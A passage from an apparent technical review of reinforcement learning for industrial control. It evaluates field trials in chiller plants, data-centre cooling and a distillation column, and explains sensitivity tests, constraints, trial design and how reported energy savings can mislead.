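Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests to detect the problem. They took a recorded state, changed one setting, kept everything else fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with the change an engineer would expect. One test started with the chillers at 42 °F and moved the setpoint up or down by half a degree. Another changed the number of running chillers.

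The expected changes came from cooling experts and from past data filtered to comparable conditions. To compare one and two chillers, for instance, the team used only hours with a wet-bulb temperature between 55 and 60 °F and looked at power use at each load. They collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the tests into one score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{\left|\hat{\Delta}_{d,r} - \Delta_{d,r}\right|}{n_r}$$

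R is the set of relationships, and D is the set of test states. The two Δ terms are the predicted and expected changes, and n_r puts different relationships on a common scale. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to install a new version.

The team reduced the networks' inputs to the settings that directly affect each prediction and a few important measurements. They also divided each network into parts with separate inputs, because the flow of water depends on far fewer settings than the whole plant's energy use does. These changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The team accepted this because they needed the networks to predict the effects of actions, and a network can predict the old records very well without predicting those effects correctly.

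The networks still did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, even though these pumps use a lot of power. The team then stopped training on the baseline controller's records, which outnumbered the policy's own data by about ten to one, and used only data collected while the policy was in control. Luo and colleagues think this helped because the policy's exploration had broken the strong correlations in the old data.

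Sensitivity tests are easy to run and need no time on the plant, so they are a good safeguard for almost any controller trained on operating records. But they can only check relationships that engineers already know, and because they change one setting at a time, they may miss errors in the unusual combinations of settings that a learned policy is supposed to discover. Before training, engineers could also vary the baseline controller's setpoints slightly and at random within safe limits. A few weeks of such data could be more useful than a year of records without this variation.

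### Dirty chillers, drifting sensors and new software

The plant also changed during the project. Networks trained on data from a chiller with a dirty heat exchanger will overestimate how much power the chiller needs after cleaning, and the policy may keep favouring other machines.

In a more surprising case, the policy learned to compensate for a sensor error. Water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45 °F. A thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so a setpoint of 45 °F delivered water at 43 °F. The policy chose a setpoint of 47 °F, which gave exactly 45 °F in the pipe and avoided unnecessary cooling.

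This works only while the error remains. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's thermometer, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F, two degrees above the limit. Luo and colleagues show such a sudden jump in their sensor data. Retraining the networks every day helps, but perhaps slowly. After 45 days under the policy's control there are about 13,000 samples, and the first day after recalibration adds fewer than 300, or about 2%. The old relationship would dominate training for weeks unless the inputs included both thermometers and the networks had learned to use the difference between them. Discarding older data would speed up the adjustment but leave less to learn from. If the maintenance crew reported the recalibration, engineers could correct the old readings instead.

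Several times during the live experiment, engineers also modified the software that turns the policy's settings into equipment commands, so data from before and after each change describe slightly different plants.

Some apparent changes in the plant were errors in the data. Sensors got stuck on one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits their readings had to be checked against. The team turned the problems found at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second site much quicker.

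### Writing down what operators know

An experienced facility manager can look at a plant and tell whether something is wrong. Listing every unacceptable situation in advance is much harder, and these managers had never had to do it. With their help and Trane's, the team wrote 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the measurements.

Some were complicated. One upper limit on a temperature T amounted to

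$$T \le \min\left(T_{\max},\; B(x) + 3\right)$$

T_max is an absolute maximum. B is a basic limit that changes linearly with another value, x, between two points and stays constant beyond them. It resembles a common rule that allows warmer water in cooler weather. Suppose x is the outdoor temperature, and B falls from 48 °F when it is 50 °F outdoors to 42 °F when it is 80 °F. At 65 °F outdoors, B is 45 °F. Adding the tolerance of 3 °F gives 48 °F, but if T_max is 47 °F, the final limit is 47 °F. The formula combines measurements with values chosen by the facility manager, who can change those values later, and the policy has to follow the new limit.

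Constraints that make sense separately can conflict. For example, one rule might require at least two chillers to run when the load is above a certain level, while another keeps a chiller off for two hours after it stops. If one chiller has just stopped and another is under repair, leaving only one available at that load, no action satisfies both rules. In the trials, conflicts among the real constraints sometimes left the controller with no candidate actions, and the baseline controller took over.

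The constraints also ruled out good actions. The team regularly compared the policy's choices with the baseline controller's and found that the baseline controller sometimes took actions that the policy would have chosen if the constraints had allowed them. Engineers then worked with Trane to relax the constraints. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

Luo and colleagues considered putting penalties for violations into the reward, as the Darmstadt researchers did for cool water, but found it very hard to get penalty values from the people responsible for the building. Filtering candidates avoids the need for these values. However, a limit that is slightly too strict can exclude a large saving, and engineers can't detect this from the energy figures alone. Comparing the policy's options with what the old rules do is a useful check, because an action that operators have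 accepted for years probably shouldn't be forbidden.

### Three months of alternating days

At each site, the policy and the baseline controller ran the plant on alternate days for about three months. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each changeover to reduce carry-over from the previous controller. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight, so neither got all the quiet Sundays.

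The weather can still favour one controller. The researchers therefore sorted the hours into bands of outdoor temperature and load, compared the controllers only within the same band, and averaged the differences according to the time spent in each. An invented example shows why this matters:

| Conditions | Rules | Policy | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot hours | 500 kW | 490 kW | 2% |

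If 60% of the policy's hours but only 40% of the rules' hours are cool, their overall averages are 298 and 380 kW, an apparent saving of 22%. Comparing them within each band removes the advantage the policy gets from its larger share of cool hours. With equal time in the two bands, the average of the percentage savings is 8.5%.

Even 8.5% is higher than the saving in total energy, which is 5.7%. Over one cool hour and one hot hour, the rules use 700 kilowatt-hours and the policy uses 660. Luo and colleagues don't say whether they averaged percentages or differences in power. If they averaged percentages, their figures probably overstate the reduction in total energy, because the policy's percentage savings were largest when the load was low.

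The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, although the policy still generally beat the rules. The researchers suggest that equipment running close to capacity leaves the policy less room to choose differently. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the researchers argue that the varied weather makes the results more likely to hold all year. Judging by their own data, though, the percentage saving would probably be smaller in a hot summer, when cooling uses the most electricity.

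In the trial with published dates, the cumulative saving grew over time. Luo and colleagues mention three possible reasons but can't separate them: the policy may have improved as it collected more data, software fixes may have helped, or autumn weather may have left more room for savings.

The policy kept the constrained measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did, so it is unlikely that the savings came simply from accepting more violations. However, the reward counted only the energy used by the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water saves energy there but can make fans elsewhere in the building use more. The limits on water temperature reduce this effect but do not eliminate it, so the saving for the whole building could be smaller than the saving in the plant.

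Engineers had also tuned the baseline controller before the trials, so Luo and colleagues conclude that the saving over an average plant would be higher than 9 to 13%. This is probably true for the project as a whole, but the extra saving would come from better rules, which an operator can use without installing a learned policy.

### Why nobody tested the parts separately

The final system combined sensitivity tests, selected inputs, training only on the policy's own data, rules for the number of chillers and several other measures. Each version of the system would have needed a long test in varied weather, so Luo and colleagues did not remove the measures one at a time to find out which ones helped.

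A calculation by Ali and colleagues shows how long such tests can take. They use a formula from ASHRAE, an engineering society that sets standards for heating and cooling, for comparing measured energy use with a statistical prediction of what the old controller would have used. Rearranged for the number of test days m, it is

$$m = \left(\frac{1.26\, t\, \mathrm{CV}}{U F}\right)^2 \frac{n}{n'}\left(1 + \frac{2}{n}\right)$$

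F is the saving as a fraction of energy use, and U is the acceptable uncertainty relative to that saving. CV is the typical error of the daily predictions, which was 8.6% at the hotel. The baseline model uses n = 365 days of data, but consecutive days resemble each other, so the 365 days are equivalent to only about n′ = 64 independent days. The factor t depends on the confidence level and is about 1 at 68%.

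With U at 50%, a measured saving of 10% comes with 68% confidence that the true value is between 5 and 15%. Even at this loose standard, measuring a 10% saving takes about four weeks, and measuring a 5% saving takes nearly four months. A component that saves only 2% would need nearly two years. Raising the confidence level to 95% takes almost four times as long.

An alternating test doesn't depend on this kind of baseline model, so the exact figures don't apply to the Trane trials. But the required time still grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. A longer test reduces random error, but it also gives the plant more time to change, and a plant does not stay the same for two years.

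This explains why the sensitivity score was so important. It let the team reject a bad version before testing it in the plant for weeks. But the score can't replace a trial, because a version can predict the effects of individual settings better and still save no additional energy.

### Evidence from buildings in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane results as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Evidence from other real buildings is growing, but much of it is weaker than the large reported savings suggest.

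Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers covering 206 tests in real buildings. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates. Many compared measured energy use under the new controller with a simulated baseline. Simulation errors are often as large as the savings, and researchers adjust the simulators themselves, which can unintentionally bias the result.

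Other tests controlled only part of a building. If a controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the room next door, which then needs more heating. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27% in tests of part of a building and 13% in tests of a whole one. Tests shorter than a week also tended to show larger savings. A new controller can use up heat stored in the walls, which is then replaced after the test, when the old controller is running again.

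This last effect also matters for daily alternation. Khabbazi and colleagues estimate that heat stored in a building can influence results for several days, far longer than the two hours the Trane analysis excluded. If the policy let a building warm up slightly, the rules would have to remove the extra heat the next day, making the policy look better. Comparing hours with similar loads reduces this bias, and the limits on water temperature make large effects less likely.

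Khabbazi and colleagues found average savings in commercial buildings of 15% in energy and 13% in cost, after excluding the tests they considered unreliable. The Trane results are similar. But most of the tests used model predictive control, and only 20 of the 154 in commercial buildings used reinforcement learning. The average is therefore better evidence that advanced control saves energy than that reinforcement learning is the best way to save it.

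A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for a month in an occupied house in a cold climate. After adjusting for the weather, they found that the learned policy used 20.9% less heat pump energy than a constant temperature setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%), and model predictive control used 18.1% less (4.4 to 30.9%). Both methods probably saved energy, but a month is far too short to show which is better.

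The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In field tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described in *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024), a learned controller used 66% less energy per hour than conventional rules, and an improved set of published rules used 45% less without learning. Compared with the improved rules, the learned controller used about 38% less energy in the field tests and 21% less in a calibrated simulation of a whole year. Both savings are substantial but much smaller than 66%, so an operator should compare a learned policy with the best rules that are easy to install.

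Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, tried to avoid a bad start by training a policy to imitate the existing rules before letting it learn in a real office. The policy used 40% less energy than the rules, with fewer temperature violations. However, the rules ran in a digital model of the office for this comparison, and the trial covered a single room of about 23 square metres. The model's average error in energy use was 7.4%, too small to explain a 40% difference by itself. Heat from neighbouring rooms could explain more of the difference, because a small room can take much of its warmth from the rest of the building.

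*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports savings of up to 28% over the existing rules at a plant that cools nine university buildings in Australia. The study uses updated efficiency curves for the chillers and a model of cooling demand based on past data. A maximum of 28% is consistent with an average of 9 or 13% over three months, since the Trane policy saved much more in some conditions than in others.

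Energy savings may be smaller in a well-run building. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tested control software in an already efficient courthouse in Las Vegas. The software predicts demand with machine learning but responds with fixed rules, so this was not a test of reinforcement learning. According to GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026), it saved 4.3% of the building's energy. Installation took 17 weeks, complaints about hot and cold rooms increased, and the operators eventually asked for the software to be switched off. A learned policy that adjusts the same kinds of settings would face the same problems of comfort and trust.

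Some projects were still well short of live control in late 2026. Ali and colleagues' system has computed valve positions for 104 units in a hotel since September 2026, but only in shadow mode, so it has saved no energy yet. The team plans a live trial to compare the policy with the existing controller on alternate days.

Trane went on to buy the building-control company BrainBox AI in January 2025, and Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (2025) announced work with both companies on Amazon's grocery warehouses. These deals show commercial interest in AI for buildings, but they don't show that a learned policy saves energy.

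Labour may be a bigger obstacle to wider use than the size of the savings. Luo and colleagues found that no standard algorithm worked without major changes, and list easier deployment in new buildings as future work. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed discuss the costs of installing and running such a system. One of those 13, on model predictive control in a commercial building, reports 239 person-days of work. If a person-day costs $500 and a plant spends $200,000 a year on electricity, a 13% saving is worth $26,000 a year, and the work alone takes more than four and a half years to pay back. A second building would cost less if engineers could reuse the software, but they would still have to check its sensors, write down its constraints and find out how its equipment responds.

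## Data-centre cooling: simulators, operating logs and what a reported saving means

At the Trane sites, the policy chose one action in twenty partly at random. A data-centre operator is unlikely to allow that, because a bad setting can overheat servers that other businesses depend on. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to train a policy without experimenting on live equipment. Meta trains its policy in a physics simulator, while a group led from Tsinghua University trains on operating logs alone. Both policies have controlled cooling in working data centres, and both groups report savings of around 20%, but the percentages measure different things.

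### Trying out airflows in a simulator

Most of the data centres Meta had built when it described its method use outdoor air for cooling, which enters on an upper floor. If the air is too cold, the system mixes it with warm exhaust from the servers, and if it is too hot or too dry, it passes through a water mist. A wall of fans then pushes it down to the servers, which stand between cold aisles that supply the air and hot aisles that collect the exhaust. The supply air has to stay between 18 and 30 °C.

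Separate control loops set the temperature, humidity and airflow, and the learned policy controls only the airflow. The old rules calculated the airflow setpoint from a few measurements, such as server load and the pressure difference between the aisles. Meta chose this setpoint because it largely determines how much energy the fans use and, in hot or dry weather, how much water the system needs.

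Training works as follows:

1. Take a recorded state of the data centre as the starting point.
2. Sample possible airflow setpoints.
3. For each one, let the simulator predict the next state and the reward, which depends on energy or water use.
4. Keep the pairs of state and action with the best rewards.
5. Use these pairs as training data to update the policy.

For example, the policy might try 90%, 95% and 100% of the usual airflow on a simulated warm afternoon. Hot exhaust leaks back into the cold aisle at 90% but not at 95%, and the fans use less energy at 95% than at 100%, so the policy learns to choose 95% in that state.

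Meta calls this approach offline because the trial and error happens in a simulator, not in the live data centre. It is not offline reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the policy tries actions during training. Training in a simulator has a big advantage over learning from logs, because engineers can simulate weather and loads that have never occurred, or a building that has only just opened.

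In the published description, the system ranks actions by their immediate predicted result, and there is no mention of adding up later rewards. Ignoring later rewards would be a serious weakness in the Darmstadt heating network, where the benefit of storing heat comes hours later. It probably matters much less for airflow, which affects aisle temperatures within minutes.

### An accurate simulator of the wrong quantity?

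Meta tested the simulator on a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the temperature outside one of its data centres fell to −2 °F (−19 °C). Engineers gave the simulator the conditions at midnight on 7 February. For the next 15 days, its only inputs were the outdoor conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow. Its predictions of the supply-air temperature had a mean absolute error of 0.5 °F (0.3 °C) and no consistent bias. On 24 randomly chosen dates in 2021, the error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

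These errors are small, but a control loop already holds the supply air near its setpoint, and the setpoint was one of the simulator's inputs. Predicting that the air would always be at the setpoint might also have given small errors, and Meta doesn't report how much better the simulator was than that.

The old rules also set the airflow in these tests. A policy that saves energy by supplying less air depends on other predictions, mainly how warm the cold aisle gets and how much energy the fans use at airflows the rules seldom chose. Meta reports no error for either prediction. The check on the Darmstadt simulator had the same limitation.

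### What the pilot saved

In 2021, the policy began setting the airflow directly in one of Meta's data-centre regions. Meta reports that over the next couple of years the policy reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and that temperatures stayed within their limits.

These savings probably came from a modest cut in airflow. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so running it 7% slower saves about 20% of its energy (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). Water use falls more nearly in proportion to the amount of air treated, so a 4% cut in water use suggests that the policy reduced airflow somewhat less in the hot or dry hours when the system uses water.

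Meta compares the policy's setpoint with the original controller's over a sample week, but does not describe a trial that alternated between the two controllers, as the Trane sites did day by day. Engineers can calculate the setpoint the old rules would have produced, but the calculation uses temperatures that the policy has already influenced. The result may therefore differ from the setpoint the rules would have produced if they had been in control all along.

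In August 2026, Meta reported that it had extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres. This policy is used much more widely than any other described so far, but Meta gives savings only for the pilot. Most of its newest AI data centres use closed-loop liquid cooling, in which a mixture of water and glycol carries heat away from the chips. Meta plans to use the same method in future designs, but a policy trained to set airflow would have to learn a different task there.

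A simulator can also stay in use after training. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba that uses a digital twin, a simulator continually updated with live measurements. The system keeps a collection of policies trained in different ways, tests them in the twin before they act on the plant, and has an expert check the result. On a real cooling system, it saved up to 4.09% of energy without breaking the operator's service commitments. The extra checks are partly a response to falling trust. In an industry survey the paper cites, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

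### Why logs make untried actions look good

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that accurate simulators of server rooms are too costly and impractical to build, and that policies trained in simulation have had hardly any success in real data centres. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, but a method that needs no simulator would still help operators who can't afford one.

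The study used two server rooms that host a video-sharing website in a large commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units that receive chilled water from elsewhere in the building and blow air across it. Every five minutes, the policy chooses a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, so it sets 22 values in a room with 11 units. The training data were about 180,000 records over 20 months from room A and 140,000 over 15 months from room B.

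In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm has only such records to learn from. Many methods estimate the value of an action by repeatedly applying an update of this form:

$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The log contains the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′, but it may contain nothing like π(s′), the action the new policy would take next. The network then has to estimate that action's value by extrapolation. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and a policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose value is overestimated. If ten actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is on average about 1.5σ too high.

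In a server room, the logs might contain only fan speeds between 70 and 80%. Within that range, slower fans used less energy and the room stayed cool. The network may estimate that 40% would be better still, because the logs contain no record of the room overheating. During training on the plant, the policy would try 40%, the room would get too warm and the estimate would fall. Offline training can't test 40%, so the estimate goes uncorrected.

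The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier actions. If every update adds an error b to the estimate for the next action, the total overestimate settles at γb/(1−γ). With γ at 0.99, the value Zhan and colleagues used, that is 99 times b.

Standard offline reinforcement learning methods penalise actions that differ from the logged ones, lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, or learn values only from actions in the log. All three approaches make extreme actions less likely. But the old controllers in these rooms rarely changed their temperature setpoints, and their fan speeds and valve openings varied little, so a policy that stays very close to the logged actions can't save much energy.

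### Adding physical knowledge

Zhan and colleagues wanted the policy to move further from the logged actions where physics gave them some reason to trust the predictions. They first trained a model of how temperatures in the room change. It represents the sensors and cooling units as nodes in a graph, with edges between nearby sensors and between each unit and the sensors it affects, so it doesn't have to learn from limited data which unit influences which part of the room.

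They also required the model to be consistent in both directions of time. One part, f, predicts how the room will change in the next step. Another part, g, starts from the later state and predicts the change back. The two changes should cancel, and the model pays a penalty if they don't:

$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \left\lVert f(z_s, z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Here z_s and z_a are compressed versions of the state and the action. If f predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.5 °C, g should predict a drop of 0.5 °C from the warmer state. The researchers call this time-reversal symmetry. It requires only that the two predictions about the same step be consistent, and doesn't mean that heat could flow back from the room into the servers.

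The policy then maximises the average over the logged states of

$$\lambda\, Q(z_s, z_{\pi}) - \left(\pi(s) - a\right)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}$$

where z_π is the compressed version of the policy's own action and λ sets the weight of the estimated value. The middle term keeps the policy near the logged action a. The last term discourages actions for which f and g disagree, which is a sign that the model doesn't understand them. As with the ten networks at the Trane sites, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

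The reward subtracts penalties for the cube of each fan's speed, for valve openings, and for air that is too warm in the cold aisles or as it leaves the units. The penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the limit. Before weighting, it is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above. This encourages the policy to keep temperatures some way below the limit but does not rule out crossing it. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such penalties may not ensure safety in unusual conditions.

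They divided each kind of penalty by its average in the logs, so that all had a similar size. This avoids the difficult task of deciding how much each kind should count. It also carries over some of the old controllers' caution, because a penalty that was rarely large in the logs gets a large weight.

### A year in two server rooms

The trials ran from January to December 2024, and the policy was in control for more than 2,000 hours in total. The operator first let it control four units in a room, then six, and eventually all of them. The researchers saw no violations of the temperature limits.

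They measured efficiency by dividing the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers:

| Controller and period | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Old controllers, 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Policy, 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Policy, 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Policy on all units, 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The reported saving of 14 to 21% is the fall in this ratio relative to the old controllers. Dividing by server energy and choosing periods with similar server loads keeps a drop in website traffic from being mistaken for better control. But the researchers did not match the periods on weather, and the largest savings come from comparing the policy in autumn with the old controllers in May.

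Cool weather can make the chilled water colder, which lets the fans in a server room run more slowly whichever controller is used. Zhan and colleagues therefore looked at the hours around when the policy took over all the units. The water temperature and the speed of the water pumps stayed stable while the energy ratio fell clearly. This makes it likely that the policy caused a saving, but it doesn't show that the water was equally cold in May. The difference between neighbouring days in May, 14 to 18%, is a safer estimate, although it comes from five daytime tests of 6.5 to 7.5 hours in each room.

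A longer comparison in room B had a similar weakness. The policy controlled four units for two weeks from 17 June, and the old controllers ran them for two weeks from 2 July. The policy used less energy per unit of server energy at every load, and its advantage grew with load. At the Trane sites, savings shrank at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The server rooms may have had more headroom, because the old controllers often left the fans at nearly constant speeds even when the load changed.

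The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly further. The cold aisles became a little cooler, so the saving did not come from accepting warmer air. But the ratio leaves out the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water, and their energy use could rise or fall. Slower fans release less heat into the room, so the chillers have slightly less to remove, but wider valves can send water back before it has warmed up much. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation, lists a small temperature difference between outgoing and returning water as a cause of inefficiency. The stable pump speed is reassuring, but if the same pumps serve many other rooms, it may not reveal a small extra demand from one room.

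### Comparisons on a small testbed

The operator would not have allowed untested rival methods in the production rooms, so the researchers compared them on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads and had to keep the cold-aisle air below 22 °C.

Zhan and colleagues' policy used less cooling energy at every load than the standard feedback controller, model predictive control with a linear model developed at Google, and four other learning methods. It also never exceeded the limit. Two of the other learning methods, conservative Q-learning and an earlier cooling algorithm called CCA, used little energy but often let the air get too warm. In separate six-hour tests at low and high load, a version trained without the time-symmetry penalty saved clearly less energy, which suggests that the penalty improves the policy as well as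 the model's predictions.

These results are weak evidence on whether logs are better than simulators. CCA normally trains in a simulator, but the researchers had no reliable one, so they trained it on the same logs as the other methods. The tests were also short, at six hours per load, and with one run each, small differences could be due to chance. The testbed logs covered a wider range of settings than the production logs, so rival methods might have done even worse in production.

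The researchers also multiplied the weight of the temperature penalty by five and by ten. The energy ratio changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and every version kept the air below the limit. Engineers therefore might not need to spend weeks adjusting that weight.

The testbed's cooling unit used 26 to 31% as much energy as its servers, compared with 3 to 6% in the production rooms. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to the testbed's small size and low load. Another reason is that the testbed unit contains its own compressor, so its ratio includes refrigeration energy, which the production figures leave out.

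### One saving, three percentages

A hypothetical data centre uses 10 MW for its servers and 1 MW for cooling, including 0.4 MW for fans. Ignoring lighting and losses in the electrical supply, the total is 11 MW. A new policy cuts fan power by 20%, or 0.08 MW (80 kW).

| Energy that the saving is compared with | Size | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 0.4 MW | 20% |
| All cooling | 1 MW | 8% |
| Whole data centre | 11 MW | 0.7% |

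All three percentages are correct. Another policy that saved 10% of all cooling energy would save 100 kW, which is more than the first policy's 20% saving.

The usual measure for a whole site is *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Everything above 1 is overhead, such as cooling and electrical losses. The example has a PUE of 1.10 before the change and 1.092 after it. According to Meta's *Data Centers*, the company's sites averaged 1.09 in 2023, so overhead was about 8% of their total energy. Even if fans accounted for all the overhead at a site with that average, a 20% saving in fan energy would be about 1.7% of the site's total.

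The same calculation works for the server rooms in China. The cooling units' energy use fell from about 4.4% to 3.4% of server energy in room A and from 6.0% to 4.9% in room B, so the policy saved about 1% of server energy. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average PUE of 1.52 across the industry. In a data centre with that PUE, the saving would be 0.6 to 0.8% of total energy. This share is small, but it could still be worth having in large data centres because they use so much electricity.

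Dividing by server energy can also reward the wrong behaviour. Servers' internal fans speed up when the supply air is warmer, and the fans' power counts as computing. If warmer air saves 50 kW of cooling in the example but adds 100 kW inside the servers, the PUE improves from 1.10 to 1.094 while the site's total use rises by 50 kW. Donnellan and colleagues note that PUE ignores such trade-offs, as well as water consumption. They recommend it for following one site over time or for spotting trends in large samples. It is much less suitable for comparing a few different sites, because climate and design affect it too.

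### Google's 40% and later comparisons

The best-known figure in this field comes from *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), which reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in a live Google data centre by up to 40%. Its chart of a typical test day shows that efficiency improved when the system's recommendations were on and fell back when they were off. It also reported the same result as a 15% reduction in overhead, which is a smaller percentage because overhead includes electrical losses and other items that better cooling control doesn't affect.

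Evans and Gao don't give the site's PUE, so readers can't calculate the saving in total energy. If the PUE was 1.09, Google's reported fleet average for 2025, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.2% of the site's electricity. At today's industry average of 1.52, it would save about 5%.

The result is also weak evidence for reinforcement learning. The system used groups of neural networks to predict future efficiency, temperature and pressure, and recommended actions based on those predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing that the controller was more than a prediction system.

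Reported savings can lose their context when other publications repeat them. Talib lists Google's later autonomous system, with cooling energy savings of up to 30%, next to a learned policy at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre, with cost savings of 11 to 15%. Percentage savings in cost and energy can differ when electricity prices vary. Talib also presents both systems as being in live use, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same Singapore result as coming from a simulation that used the centre's recorded data.

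The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites an earlier review in which reported savings ranged from 5 to 90% for simple rules of thumb and from 2 to 89% for machine learning. These ranges overlap too much to show which kind of method is better. Of the 28 control studies in the newer review, 18 used only simulation or replayed data and three reported results from a production data centre. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a second check would probably still find that more than half used only simulation or replayed data.

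Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators can achieve at their own sites. A percentage can understate or overstate a policy's contribution, depending on how efficient the site already was. In the 10 MW example, the policy saved 0.7% of the total. If the same servers were in a building with a PUE of 1.52, and fans again made up 40% of the overhead, a 20% cut in fan energy would save 416 kW, or 2.7% of the total. But much of that saving could probably come from ordinary improvements that the more efficient site had already made.

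An operator can avoid some of this confusion by asking for the saving in kilowatt-hours, along with the server load and a list of the equipment the meters covered. A steady saving of 80 kW is about 700,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents each, that is worth $56,000, which the operator can compare with the cost of building a simulator or cleaning twenty months of logs.

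## Chemical and gas plants: controllers in regular use and the evidence published for them

Since early 2022, a learned policy has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column is part of a synthetic-rubber business, now called ENEOS Materials, that JSR sold in April 2022. Yokogawa, a supplier of industrial control systems, developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several policies of the same kind were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Most of the public information about both plants comes from the companies or from trade articles that Yokogawa wrote or sponsored, and it contains few measurements.

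### Two valves and an unreliable source of free heat

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its heat comes partly from steam, which takes fuel to produce, and partly from the waste heat of other processes, which needs no extra fuel but varies. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, explains in Koul's *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (2022) that relying on waste heat saves fuel but can spoil the product. The liquid in the column also has to stay near a target level, and rain or a sudden change in air temperature can disturb it.

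Most of the plant already ran automatically. The standard method in industry is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which moves a valve according to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that chooses setpoints for the PID loops. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying and failing to automate the two valves with the existing control system and with APC. Operators therefore adjusted the valves by hand. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports a 2026 talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

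The policy sets the valves directly, whereas the policies in the Darmstadt heating network and the Trane plants sent setpoints to local controllers. It has to keep the level within 5% of its target and the butadiene pure enough to ship, while using as much waste heat as possible. The staff would like to keep the level within 2%.

### Learning from about thirty trials

The algorithm is called *factorial kernel dynamic policy programming* (FKDPP). Yokogawa (2018) announced it after a test on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, where it controlled four valves at once. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from less data.

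Like PPO, dynamic policy programming limits how far each update can change the policy. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In simplified form, the new policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_k(s,a) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

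where Q_k is the current estimate of each action's value, π_k is the old policy and η sets the size of the update. The solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}$$

Suppose a policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability, and opening is estimated from the first batch of data to be worth one point more. With η at 1, the probability of opening rises to 73%, whereas an algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimate would raise it to 100%. If closing is estimated from the next batch to be worth one point more, the probability returns to 50%. Random errors in successive estimates therefore partly cancel, which matters when each estimate comes from few trials.

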